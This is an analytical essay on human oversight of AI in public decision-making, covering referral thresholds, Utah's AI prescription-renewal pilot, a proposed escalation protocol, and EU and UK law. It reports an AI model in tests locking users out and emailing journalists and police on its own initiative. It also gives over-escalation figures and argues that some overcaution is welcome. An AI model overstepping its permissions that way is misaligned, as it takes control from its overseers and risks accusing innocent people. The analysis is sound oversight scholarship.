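Medical journals have had to define authorship more exactly than most institutions, because researchers' careers depend on it. Many of them follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. Under these rules an AI tool can't be an author because, according to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, it cannot take responsibility for the work.

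That makes answerability necessary for authorship, but the committee has never treated it as sufficient. Under its long-standing test, an author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafted the text or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. A head of department who signs off a paper and accepts the blame for its errors doesn't become an author by doing so, and neither does an officer who signs a letter unread.

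The comparison isn't perfect, because journals have to allocate credit as well as blame, and want to stop senior people from taking credit for their juniors' work. That concern doesn't apply to refusal letters, which no benefits officer wants credit for.

### Is it enough to be answerable?

Some would say the officer's letter is hers as long as she answers for it. The US courts' Administrative Office took roughly this position when it told Grassley that judges are accountable for all the work they perform using AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports. This view is practical because anyone can see whose name is on a letter, while nobody can inspect what the officer was thinking when she signed it. It also fits how large organisations already work, since a minister answers for thousands of letters she never sees. Accountability also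 gives the officer a good reason to read the letter, since she will take the blame for it.

The two judges are a problem for that last argument, because they were answerable all along and the faulty orders still went out. Two failures can't show, however, how many other orders the judges read carefully because they were answerable. A deeper problem is that "answerable" covers both taking the blame and giving an account. A rule can assign the blame to an officer who knows nothing about the claim, but she needs to know the reasons to give an account. The view therefore works for a claimant who wants an explanation only if it also requires the officer to know the reasons.

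The opposite view is that the person must come up with the reasons before she sees any draft. Mor Naaman, who worked on the opinion-shift experiments, does this himself. He told Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI because then he knows that "the seed [of the idea] is mine". *PeerPen* (2026), which tested a writing tool for people who support others with mental health problems online, found that participants kept a stronger sense of owning a reply when they supplied the intent and controlled what the AI contributed.

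A sense of ownership is a poor guide to authorship, though. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI help reduced writers' feeling that a text was theirs, and matching their personal style partly restored it. An assistant that imitated the officer's style could therefore make a refusal feel more like her own even if she formed none of the reasons in it. The better argument for putting the reasons first is that a view she formed before reading the draft can't have come from it.

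As a definition, this still seems too strict. People often get their reasons from someone else. A judge who hears a barrister's argument, tests it against the other side's and finds it convincing has formed her own reasons for the judgment, even though she didn't think of them. The officer can do the same with a draft if she goes back to the bank statements, looks for facts that would defeat the refusal and finds none. She can't form her own reasons just by reading the draft and noticing nothing wrong with it.

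The order is therefore better treated as a safeguard than as part of what authorship means, much like judging a claim before seeing advice. If the officer has already noted why a claim fails and the assistant's letter gives a different reason, she has to decide which is right before she signs. For a routine grant, she could start from the draft, as long as she can still tell the claimant why the award is £100 a week and not £150.

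## Escalation: handing a case to a person and taking a matter further

Suppose the benefits assistant finds that a claimant's sister has paid £400 into the claimant's account every month since the spring. The office ignores gifts, but if the money is wages for working in the sister's shop, the claimant has more income than she declared. The assistant could pick the more likely explanation and draft a letter to match, or it could stop and ask the officer, which would be a case referral. If the officer looks into the payments and thinks the claimant hid her wages on purpose, the office's rules leave it to the officer alone to decide whether to report the claimant to the investigators, which would be onward escalation.

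People use "escalating" for both handing a case to a person and taking a matter further, but mistakes in the second can do much more harm. An unnecessary referral wastes a few minutes of the officer's time, while an unnecessary fraud report can hold up a claimant's money for months, and the officer can't easily withdraw it once investigators have opened a file. It therefore makes sense for the assistant to refer cases readily but report nobody. Its fraud flag counts as a referral because it goes only to the officer.

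### When a referral is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's guess about the £400 is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the cost of the officer's review, and *h* the chance that she gets such a case wrong herself. If the assistant goes ahead, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it refers the case, the office pays for the review and still risks the officer's own errors. The assistant should therefore refer when

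*p* × *L* > *c* + *h* × *L*

Dividing by *L* gives the threshold: refer when *p* is greater than *c*/*L* + *h*.

Suppose a wrong guess costs the claimant £2,000 in help, a review takes £30 of the officer's time, and she gets 2% of these cases wrong. The threshold for referring a case is then 3.5%, which is the review cost as a share of the £2,000 (1.5%) plus the officer's error rate (2%). If the assistant has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected cost is £100 for going ahead and £70 for referring. At 3%, going ahead is cheaper, at £60 against £70.

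The officer in this office decides every claim anyway, so she might notice a wrong guess when she reads the finished page. But if she would catch one wrong guess in five, as in the earlier illustration, the threshold rises only to about 4.4%.

Smaller stakes change the threshold more. For a £300 cooker grant, the threshold is 12%, because a £30 review is expensive compared with the possible loss. The officer's reliability also matters, and it may depend on how many cases the assistant refers. If too many referrals tire her and her error rate rises from 2% to 6%, the right threshold becomes 7.5%, and an assistant still using 3.5% will keep sending her cases it should have settled itself.

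C. K. Chow derived a simpler version of this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and developed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, known as the reject option, the machine rejects a character when the probability of its best guess falls below a set level, which depends on how bad a rejection is compared with a misreading. The rule gives every rejection the same fixed penalty, which amounts to setting *h* at zero, as though whoever handled the rejected characters never made mistakes. In the benefits office, that would lower the threshold to 1.5%.

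Research on "learning to defer" takes the person's mistakes into account. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained models to hand over cases when a particular decision-maker was likely to do better, rather than simply when the model found them hard. Suppose the assistant has a 6% chance of being wrong on each of two claims. One depends on complicated self-employment income, where the officer is wrong 8% of the time, and the other on a handwritten letter, where she is wrong 1% of the time. With the same *c* and *L*, the thresholds for referral are 9.5% and 2.5%, so the assistant should refer only the claim with the letter.

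To learn this, the assistant needs a record of when the officer was right. A hardship office rarely has one, because most wrong refusals are discovered only if the claimant appeals.

### Why confidence is not enough

The rule also works only if the assistant is calibrated, meaning that its guesses are wrong about as often as it estimates. Suppose the assistant estimates a 2% chance of error for a group of guesses, but 8% of them are wrong. It goes ahead with all of them, at an expected loss of £160 each, when referring each one would have cost £70.

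Checking calibration is difficult when errors are this rare. If an office examines 100 such guesses and finds four errors, the true rate could plausibly be 2%, which wouldn't justify referral, or 5%, which would. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful referrals either. An assistant that estimated a 5% chance of error for every guess could be perfectly calibrated over a year, but it would refer every case.

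The assistant may also be confident because it has missed something. If it never opened the hospital consultant's letter, it will have read nothing that casts doubt on a refusal.

Offices can therefore add fixed triggers, such as an unopened document. These work like the never-delay categories for urgent claims, but they send a case to a person however confident the assistant is. They are crude and will refer some cases that the assistant would have handled well. On the figures above, a trigger is still worth having if the assistant would get wrong more than 3.5% of the cases the trigger covers.

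### Utah's prescription renewals

A pilot in Utah uses both kinds of referral. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state waived some of its licensing rules to allow this. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025.

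The system checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label or pill bottle, and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change the treatment or handle controlled substances.

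Under the agreement, the system must refer a case to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having complications from the medicine. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any AI renewal to one. Some automatic referrals have fixed triggers, such as a newer prescription in Surescripts with a different dose. However, if the system can't match the patient's name to the label, the patient gets only an email address for technical support.

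The state has since proposed stricter triggers for some drugs. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said that patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots should answer screening questions before each refill, on topics such as unusual bruising, newly started painkillers and planned procedures. A yes to any question would send the case to a physician. This makes sense for a rare but severe danger, because a very large *L* lowers the threshold almost to the physician's own error rate, and no chatbot's confidence is precise enough to use at that level. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

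These triggers depend on what patients report. The same memorandum acknowledges that a full medical record can include things a pharmacy record lacks, such as a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. If the patient doesn't mention it, nothing prompts the system to refer the case. The Office considered requiring access to the full record but recommended only encouraging it and having patients who decline explain why. It pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without the full record, and that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But it conceded that the missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which the pilot covers.

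### From approval to sampling

The agreement gradually moves the physicians' review from before each renewal to after it.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

In phase one, physicians give final approval. In phase two, they can only correct a decision after it has been issued, when the patient may already have taken the tablets. In phase three, nobody reviews most renewals unless the system, the patient or the pharmacist refers them, so the referral rules become the main protection.

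Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Doctronic was having physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement twice says the first 250 patients, and that is the rule the state can enforce. Doctronic may have planned to do more than it had to. The approved list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so the reported rule would require more than 2,000 reviews. Under the agreement's rule, with 250 patients and about 190 drugs, physicians might see only one or two renewals of a typical drug before phase two, and no renewals of some drugs.

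Phase one can end only after the system has reached 250 patients and shown consistent safety, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter answered the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and objected that nobody had consulted it before the launch. The state refused, arguing that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. This is a good argument for the safety of phase one, but not for that of phase three, which removes most of that review.

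In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months into the pilot, however, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* still placed it in phase one. (Fierce Healthcare also described phase two as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires a review of every decision.)

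### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of these escalations were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

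These figures also show how many of the cases that needed a physician's attention the AI escalated, if an overcautious escalation means that a renewal would have been fine. For every 100 requests:

| | Physician satisfied with a renewal | Physician wanted more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

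Physicians wanted more than a renewal in about 26 cases, and the AI escalated 19 of them, or about 75%. Escalating 28% of cases at random would have caught only about 28% of them. The AI recommended a simple renewal in the other quarter of the cases where physicians wanted more. In phase three, those 6 or 7 renewals per 100 requests would go straight to the pharmacy, and a 5–10% sample would usually include none of them.

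A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and agreed with the AI in most of them. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If only the remaining 3% count as misses, the AI escalated about 90% of the cases that needed it. This figure is probably too high, because the second physicians seem to have checked only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. Their review could therefore remove apparent misses but not find new ones. Some of them might have wanted a blood test in cases that the first physician had approved.

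*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreements may therefore be ordinary differences of opinion between doctors. But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so agreement can't show whether it had gathered enough. The case of the patient who didn't mention a bipolar diagnosis could count as agreement between the AI and the physician.

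The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The agreement refers to the company's "in-house licensed physicians", and Fierce Healthcare confirms that the five-month data came from Doctronic physicians. Their employer needs high agreement rates to reach the next phase, though they may still have judged every case honestly. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which should be more informative than another five months of the company's own figures.

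After about three months of the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that disagreements between the AI and clinicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But physicians had to authorise every renewal, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physicians together.

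Physicians called 31% of the escalations overcautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The threshold suggests that it should be careful about doing so. When a wrong decision does far more harm than a review, the system should refer many cases that turn out to be fine. At a threshold of 3.5%, it should refer a group of cases even if 95% of them need nothing more. The AI might therefore be escalating too little, given that physicians endorsed 69% of its escalations. The state seems to take a similar view, as it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

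### A protocol for stopping and asking

Utah's referral rules apply to one company's product. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes general rules that could apply to any agent. It is an internet draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is one person's proposal and has no status as a standard. Its seventh revision, dated September 2026, expires in March 2027.

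Sato starts with three ways an agent can fail when it needs a human decision and no rule covers the situation. In each case, the people responsible find out too late. The agent can do more than anyone authorised, stall without telling anybody, or carry on with a task that has already ended, as when the benefits assistant keeps requesting bank statements for a claim the claimant has withdrawn.

Under HEM, a software controller separate from the agent enforces the stop. When a trigger fires, the controller puts the agent's session into a pending state and sends a structured request to a named person. The agent can't change anything in the meantime. The person can approve the action, approve it with constraints, approve it with a payment, redirect the agent, end the session or defer the decision. If the person doesn't answer, the request goes to the next person on a fixed list. The operator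 decides in advance what happens if nobody responds.

An agent can trigger a stop by declaring that it is uncertain, but the most serious triggers, such as evidence of grave harm or an exhausted budget, can't depend on such a declaration. If one of these fixed triggers fires when the agent had expressed no uncertainty, the controller records the mismatch. These records would be very useful in the benefits office for spotting where the assistant may be poorly calibrated.

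The draft forbids making the serious triggers conditional on confidence, yet its trigger for evidence of illegal activity fires only above a confidence level that the operator sets. An operator who didn't want to hear about illegal activity could presumably set that level very high.

HEM also sets rules for how the controller presents a choice. The person must see between two and five options, in random or alphabetical order, with a plain statement of what each one does. At most one option can be recommended. These rules would stop the assistant from steering the officer through the order or wording of the options, but it could still leave out the repayable loan, since a list of two options is allowed.

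To deal with approval fatigue, the controller calculates a readiness score for each reviewer and watches for signs such as three consecutive approvals that each take under ten seconds. If the score is low and one of these signs appears, it refuses further approvals from that person, for 30 minutes by default. In Sato's example, a purchasing manager receives 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the time she spends on each falls from 45 seconds to less than three. A forced break might well restore her attention, but it would also delay every urgent case in her queue. A reviewer who knows the rule can also avoid the break by waiting at least ten seconds before each approval.

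Operators could never switch off human review for actions in medicine, aviation or nuclear power, and the draft lists prescription as a medical action. If renewing a prescription counts, phase one of Utah's pilot could comply but phases two and three could not, however well the AI performed. Such a fixed rule is simple to enforce, but it may be too rigid for a refill of hay fever tablets. Sato reports no tests of the protocol, so it is unknown whether people would make better decisions under it.

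### Reporting suspected wrongdoing

HEM sends evidence of wrongdoing to a designated person. An agent with access to email could instead contact the police or a regulator itself, and models have tried this in tests. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 would often take drastic action if it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and its instructions urged it to take initiative. It sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

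Both Anthropic and OpenAI now instruct their models not to report people on their own initiative. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits them from adopting goals of their own such as enforcing the law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) is less absolute and accepts that reporting severe misconduct to an outside party without permission could be justified in principle, once Claude had exhausted the alternatives. But Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out for now because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it works for, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that an authorised person has given it.

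These rules restrict the models, but the companies can still report users. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user appears to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who may contact the police if the threat is serious and imminent. As in the benefits office, software refers the case and a person decides whether to take it further.

The main argument for leaving that decision to people is that a model would accuse many innocent people. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 hardship claims are fraudulent, and the assistant flags 9 of them along with 5% of the honest ones. It then flags about 59 claimants, of whom about 50 have done nothing wrong. This is tolerable if the flags go to an officer who can phone the claimants and ask questions. If they went straight to the investigators, roughly five in six of the people under suspicion would be innocent. The model's errors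 would also repeat in every office that used it, whereas an officer who distrusts family loans harms only the claimants in her own caseload.

An assistant also usually has less information about the situation than the people it would be reporting. It can see the £400 a month but not that the sisters share a flat. Someone could also upload a forged payslip to get a neighbour investigated, and the assistant would have few ways to check it.

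Finally, the institutions that handle reports are set up for human witnesses. An investigator can interview the officer about what she saw, and her employer can discipline her if she made it up. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from losing their jobs, a protection a model does not need. An agency that received thousands of automated reports might also stop reading reports carefully, which would hurt the people who report real wrongdoing.

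### If the officer is the wrongdoer

This rule has a problem: it gives control over reporting to the person the assistant may have most reason to report. Suppose the assistant notices that six claims the officer approved this year all paid rent to the same landlord, whose bank account is in the officer's husband's name. It refers the matter to her, as the rules require. She dismisses the flag and carries on. A human clerk who noticed the same thing would be expected to tell somebody else, and many people would think less of one who didn't.

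One reply is that the rules should leave reporting to people, but not always to the same person. The council could decide in advance that any flag about an officer's own conduct goes to its internal auditor. The assistant would still only be referring a case, this time to someone with no stake in it, and the auditor would decide whether to call the police. Anthropic's constitution allows this kind of authorised channel. The officer must have no control over whoever sets up the channel, or she could have the flags sent back to herself.

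Utah's pilot has only part of this. A pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to a physician, but the physician works for Doctronic. Patients can complain directly to the state, and the chatbot has to tell them so before it handles their request. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns about, although this rule relies on the company to disclose its own failures.

Another reply is that the assistant can refuse to help, for example by declining to prepare a seventh payment to the landlord and saying why. Refusing wouldn't expose the first six payments, and the officer could still prepare the seventh by hand, but it would make a fraud that needed the assistant's work on hundreds of files much harder. The assistant could also answer truthfully if an auditor later asked about the payments, since the rules only forbid it from reporting on its own initiative.

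These replies work well in a council with an independent auditor. They are much weaker in an organisation whose leaders are all involved in the wrongdoing, because the people who could authorise a reporting channel would want it closed. There the rule will sometimes let serious wrongdoing continue when a report from the model would have stopped it. Anthropic openly accepts this drawback and acknowledges that the rule can require Claude to do less than an exemplary professional would.

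Accepting that drawback seems right for now, mainly because a false report harms an innocent person, and nobody has shown that models can tell real wrongdoing from innocent conduct using a handful of documents. The argument would be weaker if tests on realistic files showed that models rarely accused innocent people, and if an outside body checked their reports before anyone acted on them. Until then, a council worried about its own officers would do better to give the assistant a channel to the auditor than to let it choose whom to email.

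## What the law requires of the person who decides

A council can choose who receives its assistant's fraud flags, but the law limits how much of a refusal it can leave to software. In the European Union, the main limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on how organisations handle personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

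An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. A hardship office could realistically rely only on a law, because claimants have no contract with the council and someone who can't heat her home is hardly free to refuse consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, and they would cover the claim from the woman with the lung condition because her file includes a consultant's letter.

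Regulators can still treat a decision as based "solely" on automated processing under Article 22 when a person was involved, for instance by clicking to approve it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes EU guidance under which the involvement has to be more than a "token gesture". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the same view when the UK still had its own copy of Article 22. Under its *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a decision isn't solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the result before applying it. The benefits officer does this if she reads the bank statements and considers whether the savings are really available, but not if she just clicks through forty letters.

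### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided the leading case on Article 22, C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

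The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define a decision, and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a score. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The score's effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

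The Court was also concerned that if the score were only a preparatory act, OQ could not get a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which is able to do so. It also means that Article 22 prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies, and the Court added that this prohibition holds whether or not the person invokes it.

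The Court reached this result without asking whether anyone at the bank had looked at OQ's application. If the score determines the outcome in practice, Article 22 still applies to the scoring even when a person signs the decision afterwards.

### Applying the test to the officer's file

Suppose the benefits office is in an EU country. The assistant's fraud flag is the closest thing to SCHUFA's score, because it uses personal data to predict something about a person, which the GDPR calls profiling. If the officer sends nearly every flagged claim to the investigators, a court could well treat the flag as the decision. The flag is preparatory in practice as well as in name if she uses it as a reason to phone the claimant, and drops the matter when the payments turn out to be gifts.

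The recommendation to grant or refuse is harder to classify. Suppose the officer refuses 97 of every 100 claims that the assistant recommends refusing. This resembles how the banks followed the credit score, but a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether she judged the claims herself. The CJEU didn't have to decide whether the lenders had judged for themselves, because the question referred by the Wiesbaden court already assumed that they drew strongly on the score. A court reviewing the officer's files probably would have to decide whether she had, and the share of the assistant's mistakes that she caught would be better evidence than how often she agreed with it.

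The office could argue, as SCHUFA could not, that a claimant can demand a full explanation from the council, because the council both runs the assistant and makes the decision. In OQ's case, one organisation produced the score and another made the decision. Relying on this argument would be risky, though, because a dispute arose in Austria over a tool that a public body had built for its own staff.

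The Austrian employment service, AMS, developed a statistical model to help its counsellors estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors still had to discuss those chances with each jobseeker, according to a judgment by Austria's supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). AMS planned to make the model compulsory for counsellors from January 2021, but the data protection authority intervened in August 2020. Under the court's general test, which it restated in another case in June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides a later decision and so significantly affects the person.

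AMS eventually won. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that a lower court annulled the authority's decision after more than five years. By then AMS had deleted the data and abandoned the project.

The SCHUFA reasoning might also apply to timing. If the assistant ranks an eviction claim so low that the officer first sees it after the eviction, the ranking has affected the claimant at least as much as a refused loan would. Applying the judgment this way would extend it well beyond credit scores, but the Court defined a decision broadly enough to include acts that affect people "in many ways".

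### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while the EU's AI Act regulates whether the system's design and the office's staffing allow her to do so properly. The Act's Article 14, on human oversight, applies to systems classed as high-risk. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, quotes the entry that would cover the benefits assistant: systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, but not those that profile people, as an assistant does when it flags fraud from bank statements.

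The European Commission's *Article 14* begins by requiring providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight should aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. An officer who approves letters unread at the end of a long queue is arguably an example of foreseeable misuse, given how people behave when they answer many similar prompts.

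The oversight measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in, as with a page that always lists all four lawful outcomes, or specify them for the office to carry out. Article 14(4) then sets out what the overseer must be able to do:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | Know that it doesn't open email attachments |
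| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that she may accept a wrong recommendation |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that most claimants with a fraud flag may be honest |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Decide a claim from the raw file, or award £100 instead of £40 |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt all outgoing letters without losing sight of urgent claims |

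The wording is weaker than the table suggests, because the provider only has to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not oblige the officer to use any of these powers on a particular claim. It is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. When the office refuses a claim, the article does not guarantee that even one person checked.

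The clause on automation bias seems the least likely to have an effect. It requires only that the officer be able to remain aware of the bias, and in the co-writing experiments people's opinions moved even when researchers had warned them about the assistant's slant. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility unevenly, because it puts the duty to enable awareness on the provider. The provider doesn't decide how many claims the officer has to review in a day.

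The office, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend its use and tell the authorities. Finally, it must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

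A court or regulator could read "support" to include enough time per file, which could make it the most useful word in the article. The office must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and a hardship office should probably keep them longer if a claimant can still appeal.

An EU office has no duties under either article yet. Both articles were due to apply to systems like this one from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The law postponed the date for uses on the Act's list, including benefits, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on what the officer has to do.

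### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has replaced Article 22 through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and isn't retroactive.

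The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so the regulator's interpretation matters a great deal. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, ahead of a statutory code of practice. The draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), has five criteria. The person should:

1. assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
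2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. consider the relevant information and factors behind the decision.

The office can satisfy the second, third and fourth criteria with a policy and a training course. The first and last depend on what the officer does with each claim, and the ICO expects her to apply all the criteria every time. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. On this view, most renewals in the final phase of Utah's prescription pilot would count as solely automated, and so would a refusal that went out under a veto-only rule while the officer was on the train.

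The last criterion may require too little of her. If the assistant never opened the consultant's letter, the letter isn't part of the data its recommendation was based on. She could arguably meet the criterion by considering everything the assistant used and still miss the most important document in the claim.

Another part of the same section sets a different test for the intelligence services, whose processing counts as entirely automated only if it gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. Under that test, an approval button would keep the processing from counting as entirely automated even if nobody used it. Parliament chose "involvement" for everyone else, so it presumably meant that the person has to do something. However, ministers can change this through regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that say which kinds of case do or don't have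 meaningful involvement.

Failing the test also has different consequences in the UK than in the EU. An EU office that leaves a significant decision entirely to software breaks the law unless an exception applies. A UK office can generally do this if it tells the claimant about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, so the office could automate a decision about a broken cooker more easily than one that relies on a consultant's letter.

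The main risk for a UK claimant is that the office wrongly believes its officer is meaningfully involved. The office then has no reason to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, and the claimant may not know she was entitled to them. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support". It infers that few decisions are truly automated, because many systems keep some human involvement. That inference is doubtful without evidence of what the people involved do. The assessment cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but these figures are self-reported.

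Under Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments grade a system by its likely impact, and a human must make the final decision at the higher levels, a rule that Green also quotes. Departments therefore know in advance which systems need a person. But the directive leaves open whether somebody who clicks yes has made the decision, a question the British test is meant to settle.

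### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, people can't do what the policies expect of them, which fits much of the evidence on how people review AI output. Second, because the policies promise a safeguard that doesn't work, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems.

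Suppose a company offers the council a fraud detector that flags 50 honest claimants for every 9 fraudulent ones. The council could hardly defend letting it stop payments on its own. If an officer reviews each flag, the purchase looks responsible, even if nobody has tested whether she can tell the honest claimants from the fraudulent ones. When she gets one wrong, the company can say its product only gave advice and the council can say she made the final decision, so the oversight rule protects both of them but not the claimant or the officer.

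Green would make what he calls institutional oversight the main safeguard, in place of human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. If tests showed that officers caught only one wrong refusal in five, the council could no longer cite their review as the reason the system was safe.

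*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) challenges the same assumption in recent US proposals. Green's argument is weaker, however, if the first flaw can be corrected. In a 2025 notice from the Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, he mentions overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads, which an employer can change. If officers had fewer files, received them earlier and could make their own judgment before seeing advice, they might catch many more errors. A law that required those conditions would then do more than legitimise bad software.

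### Responsibility and evidence

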